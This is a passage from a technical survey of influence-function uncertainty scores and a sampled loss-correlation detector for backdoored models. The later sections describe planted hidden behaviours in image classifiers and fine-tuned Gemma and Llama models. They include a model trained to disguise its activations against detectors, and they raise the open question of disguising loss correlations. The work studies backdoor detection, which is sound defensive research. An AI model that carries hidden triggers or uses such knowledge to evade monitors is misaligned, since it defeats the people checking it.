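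The *Laplace approximation*, which David MacKay proposed for neural networks in 1992, uses only the density criterion. It treats the trained parameters as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution of plausible parameters, with the inverse Hessian as its covariance. The variance of the prediction is then $g(x)^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g(x)$, which is the variance score of the previous section with $g(x)$ as the feature vector. Suppose a hundred identical patients all had the same outcome, while another hundred identical patients were evenly split between two outcomes. In a linear model with squared error, the Laplace score is the same for both groups, while the RUE score is zero for the first group and positive for the second.

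Whether that is an advantage depends on what the user wants to know, because the data determine the prediction equally well for both groups. RUE therefore measures partly coverage and partly expected error.

### How well the resampling score finds errors

Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight standard regression datasets, covering subjects such as house prices, concrete strength and red wine quality. On each of twenty random splits per dataset, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and scored its predictions on the held-out examples. They counted a prediction as wrong if its error exceeded a tolerance, and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random wrong prediction gets a higher score than a random correct one.

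RUE did better than three alternatives for most datasets and tolerances. The alternatives were an estimate of how dense the training inputs are around the test input, a version of RUE that takes one gradient step on each bootstrap sample and ignores the Hessian, and the Laplace score. But performance varied widely between datasets. On data from a power plant, none of the four methods reached an AUROC of 0.56. Schulam and Saria don't explain this. Most of the error there may come from noise that is about equally large for every input, in which case no score computed from the input could predict it.

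Schulam and Saria also turned each score into a predictive distribution by adding a constant estimate of the noise. RUE gave the true values a higher likelihood than Laplace did on all eight datasets. It also beat the version without the Hessian on six, but only by small margins. This is weak evidence for using the curvature, since a score that added almost nothing to the constant noise term might have done nearly as well. The likelihoods were worse on all eight datasets than those published in 2017 for deep ensembles, which are sets of networks trained from different random seeds. Schulam and Saria used one fixed setting for all their networks and expected tuning to narrow the gap.

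More recent results also suggest that influence-based resampling captures only part of the uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) used influence functions to imitate the bootstrap. The resulting estimates correlated with the comparison estimates but were an order of magnitude smaller. The suggested explanation is that influence functions start from a single trained model and so leave out the randomness of training. Heavy damping or very small residuals could also shrink the estimates. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) compared a similar method with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random units switched off. On images of handwritten digits, the correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.39 for the influence method and 0.30 for dropout, but the influence method took 180 seconds and dropout took 20. The classifiers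 were only 82% and 84% accurate, which is poor for this dataset, so the result may not carry over to a well-trained network.

### Telling noisy labels from missing data

A high RUE score may mean that similar training examples are scarce or that their labels are noisy. The remedy is more data in the first case and cleaner labels or better features in the second. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) computes two scores to distinguish these causes.

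The first, which we call the jackknife score, has the same form as RUE but replaces each residual $r_i$ with $r_i/(1-\ell_i)$, where $\ell_i$ is the leverage of example $i$. In linear regression, this is the error the model would make on example $i$ if it had been trained without it. The correction matters most for isolated examples, which a model tends to fit closely because no other examples constrain it there. For the lone example in the previous section, it raises the residual from 0.09 to 1. The second, which we call the constant-noise score, uses the average squared residual for every example, so it doesn't account for differences in noise between examples.

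Nodet and George first checked both scores on a simulated curve by redrawing the whole training set a hundred times and retraining each time. Where training inputs were rare, the jackknife score matched the actual variance of the predictions, but the constant-noise score was far too low.

They then trained classifiers on two image datasets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They randomly grouped each dataset's ten original classes into two, removed one original class from the training data and randomized the labels of another. The AUROC figures below measure how well each score picked out test images from the removed or relabelled class.

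| Affected class | Dataset | Constant-noise score | Jackknife score | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Clothing | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Random labels | Digits | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Missing | Clothing | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Missing | Digits | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The ratio identifies noisy labels almost perfectly. When Nodet and George cleaned the random labels and continued training, it predicted which wrong answers would become right, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.91. Missing data, the case that matters for coverage, is harder to detect. When they added the missing class instead, the jackknife score's AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.81. The clothing results for the missing class varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

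The jackknife score did slightly worse than the disagreement among ten separately trained networks at finding misclassified images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Its AUROC was 0.86 for a convolutional network, compared with 0.88 for the disagreement among ten, and 0.75 for a transformer, compared with 0.80. Computing the score took minutes, while training the ten transformers took hours.

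### Local ensembles

Resampling changes the data and follows the parameters. Madras and colleagues leave the data alone and move the parameters in ways that the data permit. If the parameters shift by $\delta$ from a minimum, the training loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta = \tfrac12\sum_j h_j\,\delta_j^2,$$

where $h_j$ is the curvature along the $j$th eigenvector and $\delta_j$ the size of the shift along it. A shift of length 1 in a direction with curvature 0.001 raises the loss by only 0.0005. All the models we can reach by small steps along flat directions therefore fit the training data almost equally well, and Madras and colleagues call such a collection a *local ensemble*.

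The remaining task is to find how much these models disagree at a test point. Let the columns of $U$ be the eigenvectors that count as flat. Draw a random shift with mean zero and variance $\epsilon$ in every direction, and keep only its flat part. This leaves a shift $\delta$ with covariance $\epsilon\,UU^\top$. To first order it changes the prediction by $g(x)^\top\delta$, which has variance

$$\epsilon\,g(x)^\top UU^\top g(x) = \epsilon\,\big\lVert U^\top g(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

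The standard deviation of the predictions is therefore proportional to $\lVert U^\top g(x)\rVert$, the length of the test gradient's component in the flat directions. This length is the local ensembles score. In the earlier model with two features that were always equal in training, the score is 0 for the input $(1,1)$ and about 0.71 for $(1,0)$, the input whose prediction the training data leave open.

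A network has far too many flat directions to list, so Madras and colleagues find the $m$ sharpest directions with a standard method, the Lanczos iteration, and subtract the gradient's components along them. This leaves the flat part of the gradient. They can compute the sharp directions once and reuse them for every test point.

Setting $m$ too low counts well-determined directions as flat and makes the score too high, while setting it too high makes the score miss some of the directions that the data leave open. There is no general rule for choosing $m$, and memory often limits it. For their largest network, with 1.37 million parameters, Madras and colleagues used 3,000 directions, which take over four billion numbers to store. Even so, more than 99.7% of all directions were still treated as flat.

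Later work has reduced the memory required. In *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) store a compressed summary of the leading directions. The summary's size grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. They report that their method outperforms existing ones when memory is limited. The thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) restricts the random shifts to directions that leave every training prediction unchanged in a linearized network. One of its two methods for drawing these shifts is exact and doesn't compress the data.

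### Tests of local ensembles

To test whether the score predicts how much networks disagree, Madras and colleagues trained twenty networks from different random seeds on each of four tabular datasets. For each test point, they compared the average of the twenty networks' scores with the standard deviation of their predictions. The correlations were 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for house prices, 0.76 for abalone and 0.50 for diabetes. The diabetes networks disagreed roughly ten times as much as the others, which Madras and colleagues attribute to noisier data. Averaging the scores may have made these correlations higher than a user with one trained network, and so only one score per test point, would get.

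In a simpler example, the training data followed a noisy sine curve, with inputs from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2. Twenty networks disagreed strongly to the left and right of the data but much less in the gap between 0 and 1. With only two sharp directions removed, local ensembles distinguished inputs outside the training ranges from those inside with an AUROC above 0.9. But Madras and colleagues note that the gap is harder to detect because the networks mostly agree there. Since no training example lies in the gap, that agreement comes largely from the kind of curve the architecture tends to produce. The score takes the architecture as given, so it treats such a prediction as determined.

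The tabular tests with added features, mentioned earlier, also included deliberately created blind spots. The score was better than distances to the nearest ordinary example at identifying inputs that broke the training relationship. This held for every number of added features, and moderate noise in those features made little difference.

The results on the face photographs were mixed. Besides the classifier for men, Madras and colleagues trained one for the label "attractive", and they tied each label to either glasses or hats in the training data. They computed the score in two ways, from the gradient of the prediction and from the gradient of the loss. Since the loss requires a label, they tried each possible label and kept the lowest score. The table gives the AUROC for identifying photographs that broke the training pattern.

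| Score | Men, glasses | Men, hats | Attractive, glasses | Attractive, hats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local ensembles, loss gradient | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Local ensembles, prediction gradient | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| One minus the model's confidence | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

One of the two versions ranks first in each column, but neither works in every column. The prediction version, to which the derivation above applies, did worse than chance in the first case. The loss version closely tracks the model's confidence. Madras and colleagues suspect this is because the loss gradient contains a factor that shrinks as confidence rises, so the version's success on the first two tasks may have little to do with flat directions. An auditor who didn't already know where the blind spot was would have no basis for choosing between the versions.

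In a final test, Madras and colleagues used the loss version to decide which images to label next. They started with twenty labelled images of digits or clothing, and in each round they added the ten highest-scoring images from a pool of 500. The error rate fell faster than when they chose images at random, the only alternative they tried.

### Whether inverse-Hessian scores break down

Madras and colleagues object to the damping in RUE and the Laplace score. They argue that both scores are unreliable on the predictions that matter here, because dividing by a curvature near zero is unstable. Local ensembles avoid this problem because they don't require that division. The argument is plausible, but they didn't run either score in their experiments, so we have to check it another way.

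We can do so by taking a test gradient of length 1 along a single eigenvector with curvature $h$. Suppose that the Hessian is the sum of the products $g(x_i)g(x_i)^\top$ over the training examples. This is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals the Hessian in linear regression and approximates it in a network. Suppose also that every residual has size 1. The Laplace variance is then $1/(h+\lambda)$. For RUE, the squared components of the training gradients along this direction add up to $h$, so the variance is

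$$\frac{h}{(h+\lambda)^2}.$$

In the table, $\lambda = 1$, which is close to Schulam and Saria's rule, and a direction counts as flat if its curvature is below 0.5.

| Curvature $h$ | Laplace variance | RUE variance | Local ensembles score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

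The argument is correct for RUE, and the problem is worse than instability. As curvature decreases, the variance rises until the curvature equals the damping, then falls back to zero, as the sum of squared influences did in the previous section. It falls to zero because reweighting the examples never moves the parameters along a completely flat direction. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 therefore gets the same score as one with a curvature of 100, although the data determine the second ten thousand times more firmly. Reducing the damping only moves the peak to a lower curvature.

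With any damping, influence eventually shrinks as directions get flatter, because the training gradient's component shrinks along with the curvature. The formula for influence in Madras and colleagues' argument obscures this. It divides the squared component of a training gradient by the squared curvature, which suggests that influence grows without limit in flat directions. The expression is the squared length of the parameter shift, although they equate it with the shift itself.

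The Laplace score, by contrast, ranks the directions correctly. Only its scale is unreliable, because it depends on the damping, as it did in linear regression. Local ensembles have a similar weakness, since the scores in the last column depend on where the analyst draws the line between sharp and flat. They also discard information that the Laplace score retains. In the three-axis example of the previous section, a single training example lowers the local ensembles score to zero, just as a hundred examples do, unless we move the line so that the axis with one example is treated as flat.

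RUE is unlikely to fail this completely in real networks. Both of Nodet and George's scores are also zero in completely flat directions, yet they detected images of a missing digit with an AUROC of about 0.8. An image of a missing class presumably shares enough of its gradient with training images of other classes to raise the score. RUE would be least reliable for an input whose gradient shares nothing with the training data. It would also be zero for every input if the network fit its training data perfectly, because every residual would be zero.

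### Both scores on a physics classifier

*Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) computes both scores for small networks that recognise phases of matter. The physical system was a row of particles that hop between sites and repel their neighbours. The particles spread out evenly when the repulsion is weak and fill every other site when it is strong. The network's input was the system's quantum state, a list of 924 numbers for twelve sites, and its output was the phase. The network had only 720 parameters, so Dawid and colleagues could compute the whole Hessian without the approximations that larger models require.

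Dawid and colleagues tested local ensembles by shuffling the numbers in some test states, which made them unlike anything in the training data. They compared the local ensembles score with the loss the model would have if its own answer were correct, which is higher when the model is less confident. Deep inside the strong-repulsion phase, this loss rose sharply for some shuffled states but not for others, and for one it was lower than for the ordinary states around it. The local ensembles score was clearly higher for every shuffled state than for its neighbours. It was also high for ordinary states on one side of the transition, so comparing shuffled states with their neighbours is an easier test than separating them from all ordinary states with a single cutoff. They set $m$ to 12, the smallest value at which the scores began to settle for all the test points.

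For RUE they used a second network, with 1,675 parameters, that could handle both twelve and fourteen sites. They measured the spread of the loss, again assuming that the model's answer was correct. The spread was largest where the model named the wrong phase, although the calculation didn't use the true labels. It was also above zero for some correctly classified states near the transition, where similar training examples were scarce. With a fixed cutoff, the uncertain region covered ratios of repulsion to hopping rate from 1 to 3.6 for twelve sites and from 1 to 2.8 for fourteen. The narrower region for fourteen sites agrees with the physics, since the transition is sharper in a larger system.

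The absolute size of these error bars is hard to interpret. Resampling changed the loss by only about 0.1%. Dawid and colleagues also adopted Schulam and Saria's rule for the damping, but they average the loss over the training examples instead of summing it. A damping of 1 on the average is equivalent to a damping of $n$ on the sum, so it smooths over far more of the curvature than a damping of 1 on the sum would.

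Dawid and colleagues tested the two scores on different tasks, and both did well. They used local ensembles to find strange inputs and RUE to find the region where the model has trouble. These uses roughly match the strengths we would expect from the formulas. They didn't report how RUE scored the shuffled states, which would have directly tested the breakdown argument.

### Prediction intervals built from influence

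A score ranks predictions but doesn't measure how far off a particular one might be. Two methods instead use influence to build an interval around the prediction. We call the share of intervals that contain the true value the *hit rate* rather than the usual "coverage", because in this report "coverage" refers to whether the training data cover a test point.

*Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) builds prediction intervals from leave-one-out models. For each training example $i$, $f_{-i}$ is the model trained without it. Its error on that example, $r_i = |y_i - f_{-i}(x_i)|$, is a fair sample of the errors to expect on new data. Its prediction at the test point, $f_{-i}(x)$, shows how much the prediction there depends on example $i$. For an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, the upper end is the value that about 90% of the $f_{-i}(x) + r_i$ fall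 below, and the lower end is the value that about 90% of the $f_{-i}(x) - r_i$ fall above. Influence functions approximate the leave-one-out models without retraining.

In an experiment by Alaa and van der Schaar, first-order influence did not show how far the training data left a prediction open. They fitted a network to a noisy cubic curve, with most of the training inputs near zero. The intervals computed from first-order influence had the same width everywhere, even far from zero, where there was little data. The intervals widened there only after the researchers added a second-order term, which describes how an example's influence changes as the example loses weight.

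Even with exact retraining, the construction has another limitation as a measure of coverage. It responds to a general scarcity of data but can miss a prediction that depends on a single training example. If a prediction depends on just one of a hundred examples, removing that example would change it drastically. But the other 99 models, each trained without a different example, would still agree, and the 90% rule discards the most extreme values. The interval would therefore be about as wide as for a prediction with broad support.

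In theory, the hit rate is at least $1-2\alpha$ when the target is $1-\alpha$, or 80% for a target of 90%. But the proof assumes infinitely many influence terms, and Alaa and van der Schaar used two. On four small regression datasets, the intervals reached hit rates of 94% to 99.8%, so they were wider than necessary. They were better than Monte Carlo dropout at picking out the largest errors on two of the datasets and worse on the other two. The amount of computation grows with the number of training examples times the number of parameters, which Alaa and van der Schaar say restricts the method to relatively small networks.

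Tailor and colleagues instead add the test point to the training set. In *full conformal prediction*, one picks a candidate label for the test point, retrains with that pair included, and checks whether the new point's residual is unusually large compared with the others. The prediction interval consists of the candidate labels for which it is not. This normally requires retraining for every candidate label at every test point. Linearizing the network and using the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian makes every residual a linear function of the candidate label, so the ends of the interval follow from simple algebra.

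The version that worked best divides each residual by a factor that depends on leverage. For the test point, the rescaled residual is

$$\frac{|y - f(x)|}{\sqrt{1+v}},$$

where $v$ is the variance score. The interval's width is thus roughly proportional to $\sqrt{1+v}$. For the scores of 0.01, 0.91 and 10 in the previous section's example, the factors are 1.00, 1.38 and 3.3. Unlike RUE, this method gives wider intervals in flat directions, because the variance score includes the part of the uncertainty that comes from damping. Tailor and colleagues describe it as a conformal correction to the Laplace approximation.

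The intervals from Tailor and colleagues were usually the narrowest on datasets with a few hundred examples. For predicting the drag of 308 yachts with a target hit rate of 90%, their average width was 1.6, compared with 2.6 for split conformal prediction, the usual shortcut, which sets aside part of the data to calibrate the intervals. The hit rate was 87%, within the range that Tailor and colleagues accept for so small a dataset. On larger datasets, the approximation sometimes fell short of the target. With 45,730 proteins, the hit rates were 87.5%, 93.0% and 98.2% for targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. The plain Laplace intervals did worse, at 85.4%, 89.7% and 94.8%.

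Because the retraining is only approximate, the method has no guaranteed hit rate. Tailor and colleagues offer a variant with a guarantee, which trains the network on half of the data and applies the conformal step to the other half, where the algebra is exact for the linearized network. On the protein data, this variant had a hit rate of 89.8% for a target of 90%, but its intervals were about a quarter wider. Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average.

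## Checking whether any trusted example explains the output

The scores in the previous section all need the training data, which someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have. Keenan and colleagues assume that the user has only the trained parameters and a *trusted set* of examples on which the user knows the model behaves normally. Their method checks whether any trusted example accounts for the model's behaviour on a test input, and flags the output as suspect if none does. They mainly worry about a model that gives an answer for an abnormal reason, for instance because someone planted a hidden behaviour during training.

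Checking whether a trusted example explains an output requires computing the influence between a test input and examples that may never have been in the training data. The classical formula allows this in principle, since it needs only two gradients and the inverse of the Hessian. But inverting the Hessian of a large network is impractical, so Keenan and colleagues use a version of influence that replaces the inverse with random sampling.

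### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single trained parameter vector with a probability distribution over parameters. Apart from a prior, the probability of $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i\,L(z_i,\theta)\Big),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of training example $i$, normally 1. Parameters that fit the data well are therefore more probable. The *Bayesian influence* of example $i$ on an output $f$ is the rate at which the average of $f$ changes as $w_i$ increases. Raising $w_i$ takes probability away from parameters with a high loss on example $i$, so if $f$ tends to be high at those parameters, its average falls. Differentiating gives

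$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial w_i} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z_i,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big).$$

We can therefore estimate influence by drawing many parameter vectors, recording the loss and the output at each, and taking the covariance.

The Bayesian influence can agree with the classical formula, as it does for the average from the first section. The loss there is $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, and with a flat prior and $n$ data points, $\theta$ is normal with mean $\hat\theta$ and variance $1/n$. The covariance between the loss on $z$ and $\theta$ is $(\hat\theta-z)/n$, so the Bayesian influence is $(z-\hat\theta)/n$. The classical formula gives the same value when we sum the losses.

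For a neural network, sampling from the full distribution is intractable, and the user cares about one particular trained model anyway. Kreer and colleagues therefore add a term $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ to the total loss, which keeps the samples near the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. If the loss is shaped like a bowl there, the samples have approximately a normal distribution with covariance $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$. To first order, each loss changes by its gradient times the shift in parameters, so

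$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),L(z',\theta)\big) \approx \nabla L(z)^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z').$$

This is the classical influence with damping $\lambda$, apart from the sign. The next term in the expansion depends on the curvatures of the two losses and shrinks faster as the training set grows. Kreer and colleagues stress that the bowl shape is an idealization and doesn't hold for deep networks. Without the bowl shape, the covariance is still well defined, but we can't say how close it is to the classical influence.

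The higher-order terms matter for examples that the model fits perfectly, which have no influence by the classical formula. In the example of the average, two data points that both equal $\hat\theta$ have zero gradients, but their losses rise by the same amount whenever $\theta$ moves, so the losses have covariance $1/(2n^2)$ and correlation 1.

The samples come from *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, a random walk that starts at the trained parameters. Each step follows the loss gradient on a small batch of data, pulls the parameters back towards $\hat\theta$, and adds random noise. The walk is not guaranteed to sample the intended distribution in a network. Its settings, such as $\lambda$, partly define what it measures, and there is no established way to choose them.

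Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining models on 100 random subsets of the data and checking how well influence predicted the resulting losses. For a small image network, sampling did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the inverse Hessian. For Pythia-14M, a small language model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.11 for sampling, 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for plain products of gradients, which ignore curvature. The sampling result was the best from a wide search over settings, and Kreer and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the difficulty of sampling in language models. The standard deviations were above 0.1, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain. We shouldn't assume from these results that sampled influence in a language model predicts the effect of retraining, although a detector only needs it to separate normal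 from abnormal inputs.

### From training examples to any two inputs

The covariance formula works just as well if neither input was in the training data. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses it on such inputs to measure whether a network processes them similarly. Suppose the loss is a sum of two parts, one depending only on the weights that handle addition and the other only on a separate group that handles division. The two groups then vary independently in the random samples, so the losses on an addition problem and a division problem have zero covariance.

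To check this, Adam and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with a separate input vocabulary for each task. Covariances between the tasks clustered tightly around zero, while covariances within a task were much larger. They note that they didn't establish whether the network uses separate weights for the two tasks, so the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that a covariance near zero implies separate mechanisms.

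### The detector step by step

Keenan and colleagues split their trusted examples into two parts, one to drive the random walk and one to compare test inputs with. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on every comparison example and test input, and treat its answer as the correct label.
2. Start the random walk at the trained parameters, using the first part of the trusted data to compute the gradients.
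3. At each step, record the loss on every comparison example and every test input. This gives each input a *loss trace*, a list of one or two thousand numbers.
4. Compute the correlation between the test input's trace and the trace of each comparison example.
5. Combine the correlations into one score, and flag the input if the score is low.

The simplest way to combine the correlations is to average them. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also average within each class and keep the highest class average, because an ordinary photograph of a ship should resemble trusted images of ships but not necessarily those of other classes.

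### Why correlation replaces covariance

Influence is a covariance, which makes it a poor measure of how well a trusted example explains a test input. For example, suppose the samples have variance 0.01 along a sharp direction and 1 along a flat one, and a trusted example has loss gradient $(1,0)$, entirely in the sharp direction. The table uses the first-order formula to compare this trusted example with three test inputs.

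| Test input | Loss gradient | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $(1,0)$ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Ordinary, very confident answer | $(0.01,0)$ | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Mostly unrelated to the trusted example | $(2,3)$ | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trusted example explains the unrelated input best when measured by covariance, but only because that input's gradient is long. Keenan and colleagues report that anomalous inputs tend to have unusually variable losses. Correlation divides by this variability, and it also removes the problem from the first section that influences on the loss shrink as the model becomes more confident.

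*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) independently found that correlation works better. The method fine-tunes many slightly perturbed copies of a model and compares losses across the copies to find which training examples a prediction depends on. Pan, Ye and colleagues tested it on language models with seven and eight billion parameters by removing the top-ranked training examples and retraining. In most cases, accuracy fell more than when they removed the examples ranked highest by LoGra, a method that compresses gradients.

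The two methods treat flat directions differently. Daunce perturbs the parameters by reweighting training examples, so to first order it never moves them along a completely flat direction, as with RUE in the previous section. Keenan and colleagues' method uses Langevin noise, which moves the parameters in every direction. An input that depends only on flat directions therefore has a highly variable loss trace that is uncorrelated with the traces of the trusted examples.

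Keenan and colleagues also tried the *concordance correlation*, which is lower when two traces differ in mean or variance. Inputs that trigger a planted behaviour often have higher average losses during the random walk, perhaps because the behaviour is more fragile than ordinary features. But the concordance correlation again depends on confidence, and would be at most 0.02 for the very confident input in the table.

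### Why hidden behaviour should be hard to explain

The theoretical argument depends on the sharp and flat directions of the loss on the trusted data rather than the training data. A planted behaviour has to leave ordinary predictions intact, or routine testing would reveal it. Moving the parameters along a sharp direction changes ordinary predictions, so the behaviour should lie mostly in flat directions. If the gradients of ordinary inputs lie entirely in sharp directions and those of triggered inputs entirely in flat ones, the first-order covariance between them is zero.

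Real gradients overlap, so Keenan and colleagues derive a condition for partial overlap. Let $\mu_j(z)$ be the share of the squared length of the loss gradient of $z$ that lies along eigenvector $j$ of the trusted Hessian, and $\sigma_j$ the variance of the samples in that direction. If the gradients of two inputs have the same sign in every direction, the correlation between their losses is

$$\rho(z,z') = \frac{B(z,z')}{\sqrt{S(z)\,S(z')}}, \qquad B(z,z')=\sum_j \sigma_j\sqrt{\mu_j(z)\,\mu_j(z')}, \qquad S(z)=\sum_j\sigma_j\,\mu_j(z).$$

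$B$ measures overlap, and $S$ is large for gradients in flat directions. Let $R$ be the overlap of trusted with clean inputs divided by the overlap of trusted with anomalous inputs, and let $A$ be $S$ for anomalous inputs divided by $S$ for clean ones. Clean inputs then have the higher correlation with trusted data exactly when

$$R^2A > 1.$$

Detection can therefore succeed because anomalous inputs overlap less with trusted data, because their gradients lie in flatter directions, or both.

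Keenan and colleagues checked the condition on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. They trained it to recognise shrunken images of handwritten digits and then planted a hidden behaviour. Capturing 90% of the squared gradient took 208 eigenvectors for clean inputs and 1,605 for triggered inputs. $R^2A$ was 1.15, above the threshold of 1.

The formula for $\rho$ makes $R^2A$ the square of the ratio of the clean correlation to the anomalous one, so a value of 1.15 means that the clean correlation is only about 7% higher. The actual gap was probably wider, because the formula assumes that all gradients agree in sign, and in the experiment clean gradients agreed in sign with trusted ones more often than triggered gradients did. Differences in sign may therefore account for more of the separation than flatness does.

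The settings in the larger experiments also suggest that curvature plays a limited role. For images, Keenan and colleagues multiplied the average loss by 100 and set the pull towards the trained parameters to 10,000. The first-order formula then gives a direction with curvature $c$ in the average loss a variance of $1/(100c+10{,}000)$, so $c$ has to reach 100 to halve the variance. For language models, it has to reach 5,000. When curvature is well below these values, all directions get nearly the same weight, and the first-order correlation is close to a plain comparison of gradient directions. Their experiments don't include that plain comparison as a method, so we don't know how much the sampling adds.

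### Results on image classifiers

The main tests used networks from BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with planted behaviours. Each network had learned from partly altered training data to give one particular answer whenever an image carried a hidden signal. The tests covered 25 combinations of dataset and signal type. The effectiveness rating is 0.5 if a defence does nothing, and 1 if it completely stops a planted behaviour that always worked, without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. Rejecting an ordinary image counts as an error.

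With 5% of the training data altered, the best version of the detector had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. This version used concordance correlation and the best class. But no version did best throughout:

| Dataset | Mean correlation | Best-class correlation | Best-class concordance | Best existing defence on that dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
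| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (the same with 100 classes) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

For one type of signal on Tiny-ImageNet, the two versions with ordinary correlation had a rating of 0.50, which means they gave no protection. Keenan and colleagues set each detector's cutoff at the value that gave the highest rating. This makes the comparison between detectors fair, but a user who has never seen the hidden behaviour can't choose the cutoff that way. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting it so that the detector rejects, say, 5% of trusted examples.

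If many test inputs are available at once, the detector can also use the correlations among them. Inputs that trigger the same behaviour resemble one another, so they cluster away from the trusted examples. This offline version had an average rating of 0.97. Ratings were much lower when the planted behaviour came from very few examples. With 0.1% of the training data altered, they were 0.63 for the best version that judges inputs one at a time, 0.70 for the offline version and 0.59 for the best existing defence.

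### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 to give a fixed, out-of-place reply under some hidden condition. In the simplest case, the condition was a certain marker in the prompt. In a harder case, the model had to infer the condition from a description of the user. In another case, further training made the model's activations look ordinary when the behaviour was active, to defeat detectors that examine activations. They also repeated the simplest case on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

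| Model and condition | AUROC, mean correlation | AUROC, best activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, marker in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Llama, marker in the prompt | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, inferred from context | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Gemma, activations disguised | 1.00 | 0.91 |

(The first two rows are for the longest fine-tuning runs.)

The activation-based methods nearly match this method on the simple marker but do much worse in the other two cases. This supports the main practical argument for the method, that it doesn't depend on how the activations look. But nobody has reported training a model to disguise its loss correlations, so we don't know how well the method would withstand an attack designed against it.

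These tests have another weakness as evidence about internal mechanisms. The hidden behaviour always produced the same strange sentence, and the loss traces measure how the probability of the model's own reply changes. Low correlation with ordinary replies might therefore reflect the strangeness of the sentence itself, which a person reading the output would also notice.

An arithmetic test avoids this problem. It uses a model from a set built by the research group EleutherAI, which plays one of two characters and judges whether a sum is true. Alice adds correctly, while Bob always raises the first digit of the result by one, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36. Both answer only "True" or "False". With a trusted set containing only Alice's examples, the offline version separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly (AUROC 1.0). Neither character's answers look unusual, so this is better evidence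 that the correlations reflect how the model reaches an answer. But the character's name appears in every prompt, and the test problems were no harder than those in training, so the test doesn't show whether the method could detect a change of mechanism that leaves no trace in the input.

### Adversarial images

Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on out-of-distribution images, where it was competitive with existing detectors, and on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The offline version had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98 across four ways of creating adversarial images.

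*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) uses classical influence to find the training images that most help a prediction, then checks how close they are to the test image in the network's last internal layer. For a normal image, the most helpful training images are usually among its nearest neighbours, but for an adversarial image they are often far away. A small classifier trained on these ranks and distances to detect adversarial images had AUROCs of 0.95 or more for all six attacks on CIFAR-10, and from 0.75 to almost 1 on CIFAR-100.

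In the ablation on one CIFAR-10 attack, distance to the most helpful images worked as well on its own as all the features together. Choosing those images still requires computing influence, which is slow. Cohen and colleagues computed it for only 10,000 of the 49,000 training images when they scored test images. Their detector also needs examples of attacks to train on. When they trained it on one attack and tested it on others, using only the last layer, the AUROCs on CIFAR-100 were between 0.70 and 0.93.

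### The trusted set and the cost

A small trusted set may be enough. On a CIFAR-10 network with one planted behaviour, best-class correlation reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 comparison examples and improved little beyond 250. Whether the set is trustworthy matters more than its size. Keenan and colleagues tested this by adding images that triggered the hidden behaviour to the set.

| Share of trusted set that triggers the behaviour | Mean correlation | Best-class correlation |
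|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 |

Contamination probably harms the best-class version more because the model gives all the triggering images the same answer. If they are 5% of a set with ten equal classes and we group images by the model's answers, they make up about a third of one group. Images with a different hidden signal had almost no effect, even at 5%.

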